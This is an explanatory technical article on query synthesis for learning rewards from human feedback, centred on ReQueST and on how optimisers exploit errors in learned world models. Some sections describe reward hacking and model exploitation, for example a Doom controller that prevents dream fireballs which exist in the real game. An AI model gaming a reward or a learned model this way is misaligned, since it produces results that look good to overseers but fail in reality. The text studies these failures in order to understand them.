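# When query synthesis exploits errors in a learned world model

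## How does query synthesis work, and why ask people about behaviour that never happened?

In query synthesis, a program constructs examples of behaviour by optimisation, and a person judges them to show what they want from a machine. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. The reward for a board game is easy to write down, such as one point for a win, but nobody has a satisfactory formula for driving through a town. Researchers therefore collect people's judgements of driving and train a second program to predict them. The agent then uses these predictions as its reward.

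People's time is expensive, so it makes sense to ask them to judge the behaviour that will improve the reward model most. Some systems generate this behaviour in a learned simulator, so nobody has to act it out, which saves effort and sometimes avoids danger. But the simulator is wrong in places, and an optimiser searching it for informative behaviour may choose behaviour that looks informative only because of those errors.

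A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position or the picture from its camera. An action is what the agent does in that state. A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, ...). A rollout is a trajectory produced by running actions through an environment or a model of one. A world model, also called a dynamics model, is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a whole imagined trajectory. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives the probability of such a trajectory as the product of the probabilities of the action, next state and reward across all steps.

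A reward model is a learned function that predicts how a person would score a state or a trajectory. Together, a world model and a reward model are enough to train an agent without contact with the real environment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes an agent that improves this way, though its reward model learns from rewards already in a dataset. Query synthesis is for when no such rewards exist and a person has to supply them.

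### Scores and comparisons

The person who judges is the rater, and whatever the rater sees and labels is a query. Labels come in two main kinds.

One form of feedback is a score for each state or step. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), the best-known algorithm for query synthesis in a learned simulator. In ReQueST, a rater labels each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collected more detailed scores. Contractors watched a 50-frame clip and used the mouse to draw a curve under it, high where the agent was doing well and low where it was doing badly. Each curve took about 90 seconds to draw and gave the reward model a number for every frame.

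The other kind of label is a comparison. The rater sees two trajectories, A and B, and picks the better one. To learn from such choices, researchers need a rule that connects them to rewards, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards along A, and R(B) the sum along B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

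If the two sums are equal, the probability is one half. If A is ahead by 2, it is about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the choices people made. In the form that Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, use, each comparison adds a penalty of

−μ log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A)

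where μ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B and 0.5 if the rater was indifferent. Only the difference between the two sums enters the formula, so a comparison gives no direct information about which moment in a clip decided the matter. Comparisons also need a common footing. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, pair only trajectories that begin in the same state. Otherwise, they argue, a rater will naturally prefer the one that began at the goal, and the choice will reveal nothing about how well the other was steered.

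In many experiments, including all of Reddy and colleagues' tests, a program replaces the human rater and computes labels from a known reward function. This saves human labour, but Kazantzidis and colleagues consider it unusable in their setting because the real game's reward function does not correspond to the states of the learned simulator, from which their queries come. They used real people instead.

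### Why hypothetical behaviour?

The oldest motive is safety. An agent that learns by trial and error has to fall off a cliff to learn to avoid it. In a simulated arena with open edges, the conventional agent that Rahtz and colleagues used for comparison fell off more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives more everyday examples, such as a robot that drives into a ditch and an agent that writes an embarrassing email to somebody's boss. Human feedback alone does not solve this problem, because if raters judge only what the agent has done, it has to drive into the ditch before anyone can object. A world model can generate a picture of the agent going over the edge, which a rater can mark as unsafe without the agent having to fall.

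A second reason to ask about hypothetical behaviour, unrelated to danger, is that rare situations can reveal more about what a person wants than common ones. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway train from a track with several people on it to a track with fewer. They compare a consequentialist reward function, which counts the people harmed, with a deontologist one, which forbids harming somebody by diverting the train. The two functions agree when one of the tracks is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people, so even a thousand labels on such states would fit both. They disagree only when more people are on the current track and some are on the other. That state hardly ever occurs, but a single label on it would show which function matches the rater's preferences.

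The trolley case is an argument by example with no experiment behind it, but Reddy and colleagues built a small test environment on the same logic. An agent moves around a square map with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. In training it starts close to the goal and almost never sees the trap. At deployment it starts at the far corner, with the trap in its way. Labels on the agent's behaviour in training are little help in teaching it to avoid the trap, so somebody has to ask about behaviour near the far corner.

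One could also pick queries from a pool of recorded or randomly generated trajectories. The advantages of synthesis, according to Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, are that it avoids scoring a large pool of candidates and can produce examples the pool does not contain. Kazantzidis and colleagues object that the optimisation is slow and keeps the rater waiting. They instead have a person play for a few minutes inside the learned simulator, deliberately visiting unsafe states, and take the queries from those recordings. The behaviour is just as hypothetical, but a person chose the actions instead of an optimiser.

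### ReQueST, step by step

The algorithm starts by fitting a generative model of trajectories, that is, a model that assigns each trajectory a likelihood. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on trajectories of an agent acting at random, and its formula is

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The factor p(s₀) covers how episodes begin, and the remaining factors are the world model. No factor measures how likely the actions are, so a string of steering movements that no driver would make is not penalised, provided each state follows properly from the one before. This is deliberate, because the aim is to produce unusual behaviour. Collecting data for the world model by random exploration can itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues answer that one world model can serve many tasks, so exploration need not be repeated for each, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random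 data. Rahtz and colleagues took up the second suggestion by having twenty contractors record about 15,000 trajectories, with instructions to explore everywhere and never to fall.

When states are images, the algorithm also trains an encoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers (32 in the Car Racing video game), and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. It then runs the optimisation on these lists.

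Next comes the synthesis. The program searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is the acquisition function, a proxy for how informative a label on τ would be. The second term is a realism constraint, meant to keep synthesised trajectories close to what the environment produces. It rewards trajectories that are likely under the generative model, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to J. Only J counts when λ is zero, while a large λ keeps the query close to high-probability trajectories and may make it uninformative. The whole formula is differentiable, so the search can use gradient steps.

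The rater labels the result, and the algorithm adds the labels to the training data and trains the reward model on the enlarged set. In the original ReQueST, the reward model is an ensemble of four neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network outputs probabilities for good, unsafe and neutral. The algorithm averages these across the networks, multiplies each average by a fixed value for its class, and adds the results to get the reward. In the map task the values were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, so a step with an average probability of 0.5 each for good and unsafe has a reward of −4.5.

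The cycle then repeats until the rater is satisfied with what they see in the queries. To start it, the researchers supply a few labelled demonstrations, which need not be good.

The agent acts in the real environment only after that, using a planning method called model-predictive control. At each decision, it simulates possible action sequences in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards for each, carries out the first part of the best sequence, and then plans again. Rahtz and colleagues' agent compared 128 random 100-step sequences each time and executed the first 50 steps of the best one. The world model therefore supplies both the queries from which the reward model learns and the simulated futures among which the agent later chooses.

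### The four acquisition functions

In principle, J should be the value of information, meaning how much better the final agent would perform if the rater labelled this trajectory. Nobody can compute that for realistic problems, because it requires averaging over all possible trajectories under the best policy for a reward model that does not exist yet. Reddy and colleagues instead use four substitutes and synthesise one query for each in every round.

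The uncertainty function looks for disagreement in the ensemble of reward models:

Jᵤ(τ) = average over the steps of τ of (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here m is the number of networks, pᵢ is the class probabilities from network i, p̄ is their mean, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The score is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, even if those are split evenly between good and unsafe. It is high when the networks confidently predict different classes, so a label will correct at least one of them.

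The high-reward function is the predicted reward itself:

J₊(τ) = Σ R̂(s, a, s′)

with the sum running over the steps of the trajectory. It exists to catch reward hacking, the case where an agent collects high predicted reward for behaviour that nobody wants. If the reward model mistakenly scores spinning in circles as excellent, maximising J₊ will tend to produce spinning in circles, and the rater can mark it down before any agent is let loose.

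The low-reward function, J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ), favours the trajectories that the reward model predicts to be worst, so that the rater can confirm or correct the model's predictions of danger. Reddy and colleagues include it because unsafe states are otherwise scarce in the training data, not as a proxy for the value of information.

The novelty function ignores predicted reward and asks how far a trajectory lies from the set D of those the rater has already labelled:

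Jₙ(τ) = (1/|D|) Σ d(τ, τ′), summed over τ′ in D

The distance d between τ and τ′ is the average of −exp(−‖f(s) − f(s′)‖) over all pairs of a state s from τ and a state s′ from τ′, where f is the encoder. Because of the exponential, once a state is well away from everything in D, moving it further barely raises the score. Novelty is most useful in the early rounds, before the networks have learned enough for their disagreements to be informative.

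Rahtz and colleagues began with 500 clips of random behaviour, then synthesised 100 clips for high predicted reward and 100 for low. They synthesised none for uncertainty or novelty. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) applies query synthesis to comparisons, using a learned world model to generate the pairs.

None of the four functions measures whether the world model is accurate. Three of them depend on the reward model, and the fourth depends on distance from labelled data. ReQueST has several reward models but only one world model, so the disagreement in Jᵤ doesn't measure errors in the dynamics. Only the log p(τ) term favours realistic trajectories, and it is computed from the world model itself.

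### Collocation and shooting

How much protection log p(τ) gives depends on what the optimiser is free to change, and there are two standard arrangements.

In shooting, the optimiser changes only the actions, and the world model predicts the states that follow. It predicts the second state from the starting state and the first action, then the third state from the second state and the second action, and so on to the end. The trajectory is therefore always consistent with the model, whatever the actions are.

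In collocation, the states are free variables as well. Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation*, who use it for robot planning in a learned model, write the problem as

maximise Σ r(sₜ) over states and actions, subject to sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

where f is the learned dynamics. The attraction is that the search becomes easier. In shooting, a small change to an early action alters every later state, and over a long horizon the optimiser gets stuck. In collocation each state interacts only with its neighbours. But until the constraint holds, the trajectory can contain things that the model itself rules out. Rybkin and colleagues show a robot that has to push a thermos with a stick, and halfway through the optimisation the stick is flying through the air "without an apparent cause". For them this is a passing stage. Their method raises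 the price of a violation until the plan is close to feasible.

ReQueST in its general form is collocation with a fixed price. The states are free, and λ log p(τ) is all that ties them to the model. A short calculation shows how loose the tie is. Suppose the world model predicts the next state with Gaussian uncertainty of variance σ², and suppose that moving the next state a distance δ away from the prediction raises J by gδ. The likelihood term then charges λδ²/(2σ²), and the best choice for the optimiser is

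δ = gσ²/λ

For any finite λ, this departure from the prediction is above zero as long as there is something to gain. It also grows with σ², so the optimiser departs furthest where the world model's uncertainty is greatest. This happens at every step, so over fifty steps the small departures can lead to a state that no sequence of actions would reach. These conclusions follow from the form of the objective under simple assumptions, not from measurements of any system.

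Reddy and colleagues can also run ReQueST as shooting, which they denote λ = ∞, and did so for Car Racing because collocation had produced queries that people could not have understood. They also describe an intermediate form between collocation and shooting. Their Car Racing world model predicts five candidate next states, each with a weight, and the optimiser can change the weights for a penalty but must blend those five candidates. For Car Racing they also took the starting state from a recorded episode, since an optimiser free to invent one could start somewhere no car has ever been. Rahtz and colleagues use plain shooting. They start from a real frame and backpropagate through the reward model and the world model to optimise only the actions.

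### Two routes to an impossible query

W is the set of trajectories that the real environment can produce, and M is the set that the world model can produce. An impossible query is a trajectory outside W, and it can arise in two ways.

One is departure from the model. The optimiser departs from M because doing so raises the acquisition function by more than the likelihood term penalises it, and the resulting trajectory is also impossible in the world, as with the flying stick. Collocation allows this, a higher λ limits it, and shooting prevents it almost entirely. The exception arises because ReQueST's shooting follows the average of the model's predictions. If the model gives equal odds to a car passing left or right of a tree, the average path goes through the tree.

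The other route is error in the model, which can allow a trajectory that is impossible in the world. The query is then inside M but outside W. Rahtz and colleagues describe a mild case in one of their environments, where the world model tended to put red blocks in arbitrary places if they were out of view in the first frame. A trajectory past such a block is fully consistent with the model, so shooting cannot exclude it. No value of λ can exclude it either, because log p(τ) comes from the same mistaken model, which may even assign the trajectory a high likelihood.

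Earlier work on query synthesis hardly had to consider this, because the researchers wrote down the dynamics themselves. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) synthesised pairs of driving trajectories for people to compare. Each pair had to satisfy the system's dynamics, and the method looked for the pair whose answer would eliminate the largest volume of candidate reward functions. They proved a bound on the number of rounds the method needs to converge, and tested it in simulated driving and then with real people. When the dynamics are known, M and W coincide, or differ only as far as the equations simplify a real car. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) and its successor, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), define the person's reward function only on feasible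 trajectories, so their mathematics doesn't cover what a person would think of an infeasible one. ReQueST's reward model accepts any state, action and next state, so it also predicts people's judgements of infeasible trajectories, well or badly.

### Impossible, off-distribution, unreadable

Impossibility is easy to confuse with two other defects. An off-distribution query lies far from a model's training data, whether or not it could happen. An unreadable query is one where the rater cannot tell what is happening. A query may have all three defects or only one.

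Synthesised queries can be impossible, off-distribution or unreadable, and these are different problems. In the arena used by Rahtz and colleagues, apples disappear only when the agent eats them, so a clip in which an apple vanishes before the agent reaches it is impossible. Each frame still looks ordinary, and any rater can follow the clip. When Reddy and colleagues used shooting to maximise novelty, they got a query showing a car standing still on the road. This is off-distribution for a model trained mostly on moving cars, but it is possible and clear. In the world model of Rahtz and colleagues, long rollouts sometimes dissolved into an unreadable jumble of colours. The actions behind them may have been ordinary, and the real environment would have shown a sensible picture for them.

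A query can also be hard to answer when both trajectories are possible and readable but too similar. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) reports that the volume-removal method of Sadigh and colleagues can produce two almost indistinguishable trajectories, which leaves the rater with no basis for choosing between them.

These distinctions matter because a remedy for one defect can be useless or harmful for another. Making the pictures sharper doesn't stop an apple from vanishing, and a rule against everything off-distribution would exclude the trolley question, which was the reason for synthesising queries. Even impossible queries are sometimes useful. In the map task of Reddy and colleagues, each query is a single step from the agent's starting corner to any point on the map, with λ at zero. The agent can move at most 0.01 per step, and the far corner is about 1.41 away, so a query there shows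 a jump about 141 times longer than the agent can make. The reward model still learned where the trap was, because the simulated rater checked only whether the jump ended inside the trap. The endpoint was a real position, so the rater could label it correctly even though the jump was impossible.

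## Why does an optimiser find the errors of a learned world model?

Query synthesis compares many candidate trajectories and keeps the one with the highest score. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the world model is wrong about it in a way that raises its score. If queries were instead drawn from the model at random, a few bad predictions would do little harm, because most queries would miss them.

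### Picking the best of many estimates

Suppose 1,000 candidate trajectories would all earn the same return (the sum of the rewards along a trajectory) in the real environment. The world model estimates each return with an independent error, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the optimiser picks the trajectory with the highest estimate. The highest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 on average, so the model overestimates the chosen trajectory's return by about that much, and the trajectory's apparent lead over the others is due entirely to error.

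Smith and Winkler analysed this effect in decision-making generally in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three alternatives that are all worth exactly zero. The estimate for the one that looks best is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations too high. This excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, to about 2 for thirty and 4.9 for a million.

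If every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even if that estimate is too high. When the true returns and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is real. Choosing the highest estimate becomes a problem when the model is much more accurate in some places than in others, as learned models usually are.

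Suppose 990 of the candidates pass through states that the training data covered well, with an error of 0.1, and the other ten pass through states that it hardly covered, with an error of 3. The true returns are still all equal. The best of the 990 has an estimate of about 0.3, and it wins only if all ten of the others have lower estimates. The probability of that is about 0.54¹⁰, or one in 450. The ten therefore supply the winner 99.8% of the time, although they make up only 1% of the candidates, and the winner's estimated return is about 4.6 too high.

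Even if each of the ten would really earn 2 less than the rest, one of them would still come first about 92% of the time, whereas a random pick would be one of them 1% of the time.

This calculation uses invented numbers and assumes independent errors. Similar trajectories share errors, so a thousand near-copies amount to fewer than a thousand independent draws. Measuring how much an optimiser gains from a real model's errors requires experiments.

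### A shooting game without shots

The best-known case, from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), uses a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the agent. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rollouts of an agent acting at random and trained a world model on them to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, which they call a dream, and moved the controller to the real game.

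In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters in the learned model from firing a single fireball during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. These tricks don't exist in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the internals of the game engine.

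Their remedy was to add randomness. The world model outputs a probability distribution over possible next frames, and the temperature setting controls how widely the program samples from it. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game over 100 rollouts. The figure after each ± is the spread.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
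| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | none | 210 ± 108 |

The two controllers with almost perfect dream scores did slightly worse in the real game than random actions. Their dream rollouts are hallucinated successes, in which the world model predicts success for actions that would fail in reality. The controller that did best in the real game had a mediocre score in the dream.

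At a temperature of 0.10, the dream monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, so nearly any controller gets a perfect score without the optimiser having to find an error. The extinguished fireballs are better evidence of model exploitation, because the gain depended on how the agent moved.

This case is directly relevant to query synthesis because Reddy and colleagues built their Car Racing world model with Ha and Schmidhuber's method. But ReQueST's shooting method uses the model's average prediction, so it lacks the randomness that made the dream harder to exploit.

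### Longer searches and worse plans

If selection is the cause, more searching should make the problem worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, using published world models that predict future images in compressed form. Their main planner was the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to a goal image, samples new sequences near those 30, and repeats. They ran the current plan in the true simulator after every round.

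In a task called Wall, where the agent has to get through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. At round 30, the planner failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, this share was between 14% and 68% for seven and at most 8% for the other six. The high figures for Wall are partly due to position labels in the released training data that do not match the pictures.

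One remedy is to forbid actions more extreme than any in the training data. This cut the loss on Wall from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on a task with a robot arm and a cube, because the failed plans consisted almost entirely of ordinary actions in an order whose outcome the model mispredicted.

The type of optimiser also matters. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) compared the cross-entropy method with gradient descent on the actions in a simple maze. Gradient descent steadily reduced the predicted distance to the goal but hardly reduced the true distance. With the cross-entropy method, the predicted and true distances were almost the same. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that gradient steps lead more easily to states outside the training data.

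Sampling methods are not safe either. Tian and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method with the same family of world model, and it lost none of its 50 solved problems in the maze but half of them on Wall. The comparison is still a concern for ReQueST, which synthesises queries with gradient steps. In ReQueST's general form, these steps also change the states, and *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) warns that tiny changes to a learned model's input state can produce misleading gradients. The planner in that paper blocks gradients through the model's input states.

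All of these experiments involve planners pursuing a goal, with no rater and no reward model to train. They show that optimisers find errors in current world models, and that the damage varies widely between tasks.

### How small errors grow

A world model makes each prediction from the one before, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state overlap with the true ones by at least 99%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the predicted and true distributions over states after t steps overlap by at least 0.99ᵗ. This lower bound is 61% after 50 steps, the length of the clips that Rahtz and colleagues showed to raters, and 37% after 100.

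The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns errors of this kind into a limit on how wrong a policy's value can be. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The discount factor γ is below 1, and 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter. In words, the lemma is that if a model's one-step predictions are nearly right in every state, then every policy has nearly the same value in the model as in reality, and the permitted difference grows with the square of the horizon. In symbols, for rewards between 0 and 1,

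|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the value in reality and V̂ is the value in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step. ε_T is the largest error in predicting the next state, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. The last term contains a square because a wrong transition puts the rollout in the wrong place for all the remaining steps, so it can affect more than one step's reward.

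An overlap of 99% means ε_T = 0.02. If the rewards are exact and γ is 0.9, the lemma limits the error to 0.9, and the highest possible value is 10. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 99 out of a possible 100, which is practically no limit at all. Lobel and Parr replace the right-hand side with

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

and prove, with a pair of two-state examples, that nobody can improve on it. For the same two cases the new limits are 0.83 and about 50. So even the best possible bound allows half of the total value to be wrong over an effective horizon of 100 steps when each step is 99% right.

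Optimisation undermines the lemma because the lemma's error bound must hold in every state. ε_T is therefore the error in the worst state, whereas training reduces the average error on recorded data. A model can have a tiny average error and still be completely wrong in states that the data never included. If an optimiser can reach those states, the lemma permits almost any error, and optimising the score favours those states whenever the error raises it.

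### Why more data and bigger models leave errors behind

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a large enough world model would learn the laws of its environment and so have no bad regions. The researchers trained video generators with up to 310 million parameters on up to 3 million clips of simulated balls that roll, collide and fall. They then showed the generators the first three frames of a new clip and measured the speed of the balls in the frames that the generators produced.

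For balls rolling at constant speed, the largest model's average error was 0.012 when the speeds and sizes were within the training range. Measurement alone accounts for 0.010 of that, so the predictions were nearly perfect. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. More training data did not steadily reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips.

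Kang and colleagues call the pattern in these mistakes "case-based" generalisation, meaning that the model imitates the nearest training example instead of applying a general rule. They trained one model only on fast balls, moving in both directions. When it was shown slow balls, some of them suddenly reversed direction, apparently because a fast ball going the other way was the closest match in the training data. Another model had seen only red balls and blue squares. When its first frames showed a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square, and it turned red squares into balls. It did this in all 1,400 tests.

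Scale did help with new combinations of familiar things. In a more complex setting with up to eight kinds of object, people judged 67% of the generated videos of unseen combinations physically abnormal when the model had trained on 6 combinations, but only 10% when it had trained on 60. A synthesised query that puts a familiar car on a familiar bend may therefore be fairly safe, but one in which the car goes faster than any recorded car is riskier.

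These generators were small by current standards and predicted video without taking actions as input. But a recent survey, *World Models* (2026), similarly describes current video generators as capturing regularities, such as objects generally falling, without enforcing physical laws as hard constraints.

### Queries head for unfamiliar states on purpose

A planner with a fixed goal enters unfamiliar states only when the model predicts high reward there. Query synthesis also seeks them out because they are unfamiliar. ReQueST's uncertainty and novelty scores favour states that are new to the reward model, and the world model is often least accurate in those states too. In the example with 1,000 candidates, this is like adding a bonus to the scores of the ten poorly covered trajectories.

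The states that are new to the reward model only partly overlap with those that are new to the world model, because the two learn from different data. The reward model is trained on labelled trajectories and the world model on recorded ones, which can be far more numerous. In the first rounds, most states are missing from the reward model's data but well covered by the world model's, so a query can be both informative and accurate. Later, as labels cover the ordinary cases, the remaining disagreement should lie increasingly in states missing from both datasets. If so, the danger grows as training goes on. This is an inference from the form of the scores, not a measured result.

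An error can also raise the uncertainty score directly. When the world model produces a smeared frame or turns one object into another, the reward networks receive an input unlike anything in their training data. Networks with different starting weights tend to disagree about such inputs, so the error itself makes the trajectory look informative.

The high-reward score favours world-model errors that raise the predicted reward. If the world model lets a car slide through a barrier onto fresh road, and the reward model gives points for fresh road, then maximising predicted reward will tend to find trajectories that pass through the barrier. The score is meant to expose faults in the reward model, but it does not separate them from this fault in the world model. The low-reward score has the opposite bias and favours errors in which the world model predicts a disaster without a cause.

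The scores are still useful. Reddy and colleagues compared optimised queries with trajectories sampled at random from the same generative model. The optimised queries led to a clearly better driver in Car Racing and to faster learning in the two other tests. In these tests, which used only simulated raters, the benefit of asking about unusual states outweighed any harm from the model's errors.

### When does a wrong model reverse a ranking?

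Every learned model is wrong somewhere, so the useful question is which errors matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give an answer based on order. Let J(π) be the value of a policy π under the true dynamics and Ĵ(π) its value under the world model. The true dynamics and the model are exploitable, relative to a given reward and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

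J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The model ranks π′ above π, although π is better in reality. A model that overrates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable in this sense, because it still ranks the policies correctly.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues set aside two uninteresting cases, one where all the policies have the same value under either the model's dynamics or the real ones, and one where the policies have the same ranking under both. They find that whether any other imperfect model can avoid a reversal depends on the set of policies.

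If policies may change over time (non-stationary policies), no other model can. The proof mixes two policies in varying proportions and uses the fact that the mixture's value changes linearly with the proportions under both dynamics.

For policies that stay the same over time, the result holds for any set that contains an open set, roughly a policy together with all slight variations of it. Each policy is a point in a space of action probabilities. If some small step in this space raises the value in reality and lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the step form a reversed pair. If there is no such step anywhere, the two values always rise and fall together, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the two rankings must then be identical. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in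 a given state, because those sets also contain open sets.

Finite sets of policies are harder to analyse. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, given a reward function and a finite set of policies, there is always a second reward function that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair, for instance by treating two of them as equal. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a condition that the original proof needed.) This guarantee does not extend to world models. The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy collects a reward at every step whatever the dynamics, another never collects any, and the third always collects an amount in between. Every possible world model therefore ranks the three policies the same way. Nothing in this example is exploitable, so it does not prove that exploitation is unavoidable in finite sets. The general question is open, and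 it matters in practice because some planners choose from a short list, as Rahtz and colleagues' agent did with its 128 random action sequences.

The theory also connects model exploitation with reward hacking, which Skalse and colleagues define in the same way, as a reversal between two reward functions in one environment. Suppose π is better than π′ under the true dynamics, but a wrong world model reverses their order. We can count how often each policy takes each action in each state under the true dynamics, discounting later visits, and define a new reward as the count for π′ minus the count for π. Under this reward, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences between their counts, which is positive. The new reward therefore causes the same reversal even when the dynamics are correct. Since any reversal caused by a wrong world model could also have come from a wrong reward function,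 a bad choice of policy is not enough to show which one was wrong.

Some errors in a reward function change the ranking of policies in ways that no error in the dynamics can. For example, suppose one reward function gives a point for pressing the left button and another gives a point for pressing the right button. The two functions rank a policy that always presses left and a policy that always presses right in opposite orders. An error in the dynamics couldn't reverse the ranking, because neither policy's reward depends on what happens after a press.

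### The safe horizon

A reversal may be too small to matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a relaxed version. A model is ε-exploitable if there is a pair of policies where reality prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. With Lobel and Parr's bound they derive a horizon within which this cannot happen. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the true and the predicted next-state probabilities, which is half of ε_T and lies between 0 and 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, no set of policies is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

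H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If ε = 1, meaning that a reversal worth one step's full reward is tolerable, and δ = 0.01, then the square root is √400 = 20 and H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. Cutting δ to 0.0001 raises H to 101, so reducing the error a hundredfold lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold. An effective horizon of 50 steps would require a δ of about 0.0004 in the worst state.

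Models that predict images are unlikely to come near that figure, because total variation distance does not measure how similar two outcomes are. If the true next frame is certain and the model assigns probability 1 to a frame that differs by one pixel, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. The theorems also assume a finite number of states and compare policies, whereas a query is a single trajectory. ReQueST's scores resemble rewards in that each is a sum or an average over steps, so by analogy the theorems suggest, but do not prove, that a wrong world model will rank some queries in the wrong order of informativeness.

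The theorems also don't show that a reversal is large, or that a particular optimiser will find it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare their bound with the actual reversals in some three-state examples, where the highest possible value is 10. The actual gap is 0.66 against a bound of 8.79 in one exploitable pair, and 4.35 against 8.52 in another. The bound is exact only for the worst pair of models with a given δ. Results also vary widely in practice. The world models that Tian and colleagues tested are all imperfect, but in six of the thirteen combinations the planner kept at least 92% of the problems it had solved along the way.

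## Has query synthesis produced impossible or unreadable queries in experiments?

Query synthesis has produced both impossible and unreadable queries. When Reddy and colleagues first ran ReQueST on images, it produced queries that nobody could follow, and the people who labelled clips for Rahtz and colleagues saw apples vanish and reappear. It is harder to establish how often this happens, because neither team counted its bad queries and several of the relevant experiments used a program as the rater, which will label a query whether or not it makes sense.

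### Three tests with a simulated rater

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, on the square map with the trap, and in Car Racing, a video game that shows the track from above. A program labelled the queries in all three, and each result is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

In the digit test, the algorithm synthesises a single picture instead of behaviour, and the simulated rater names the digit in it. The training environment contains only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, so a classifier that learns from ordinary training pictures is tested on digits it was not trained on. ReQueST had an advantage because Reddy and colleagues trained its image model on all ten digits, so it could draw the missing ones.

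In the map test, the researchers wrote the dynamics by hand. The next position is the current position plus the agent's velocity, with a little random noise. This model has no learned errors for an optimiser to exploit, so an impossible query can arise only when the optimiser departs from the model. Car Racing is the only one of the three tests with learned dynamics, so all of the study's evidence about errors in a learned world model comes from that test.

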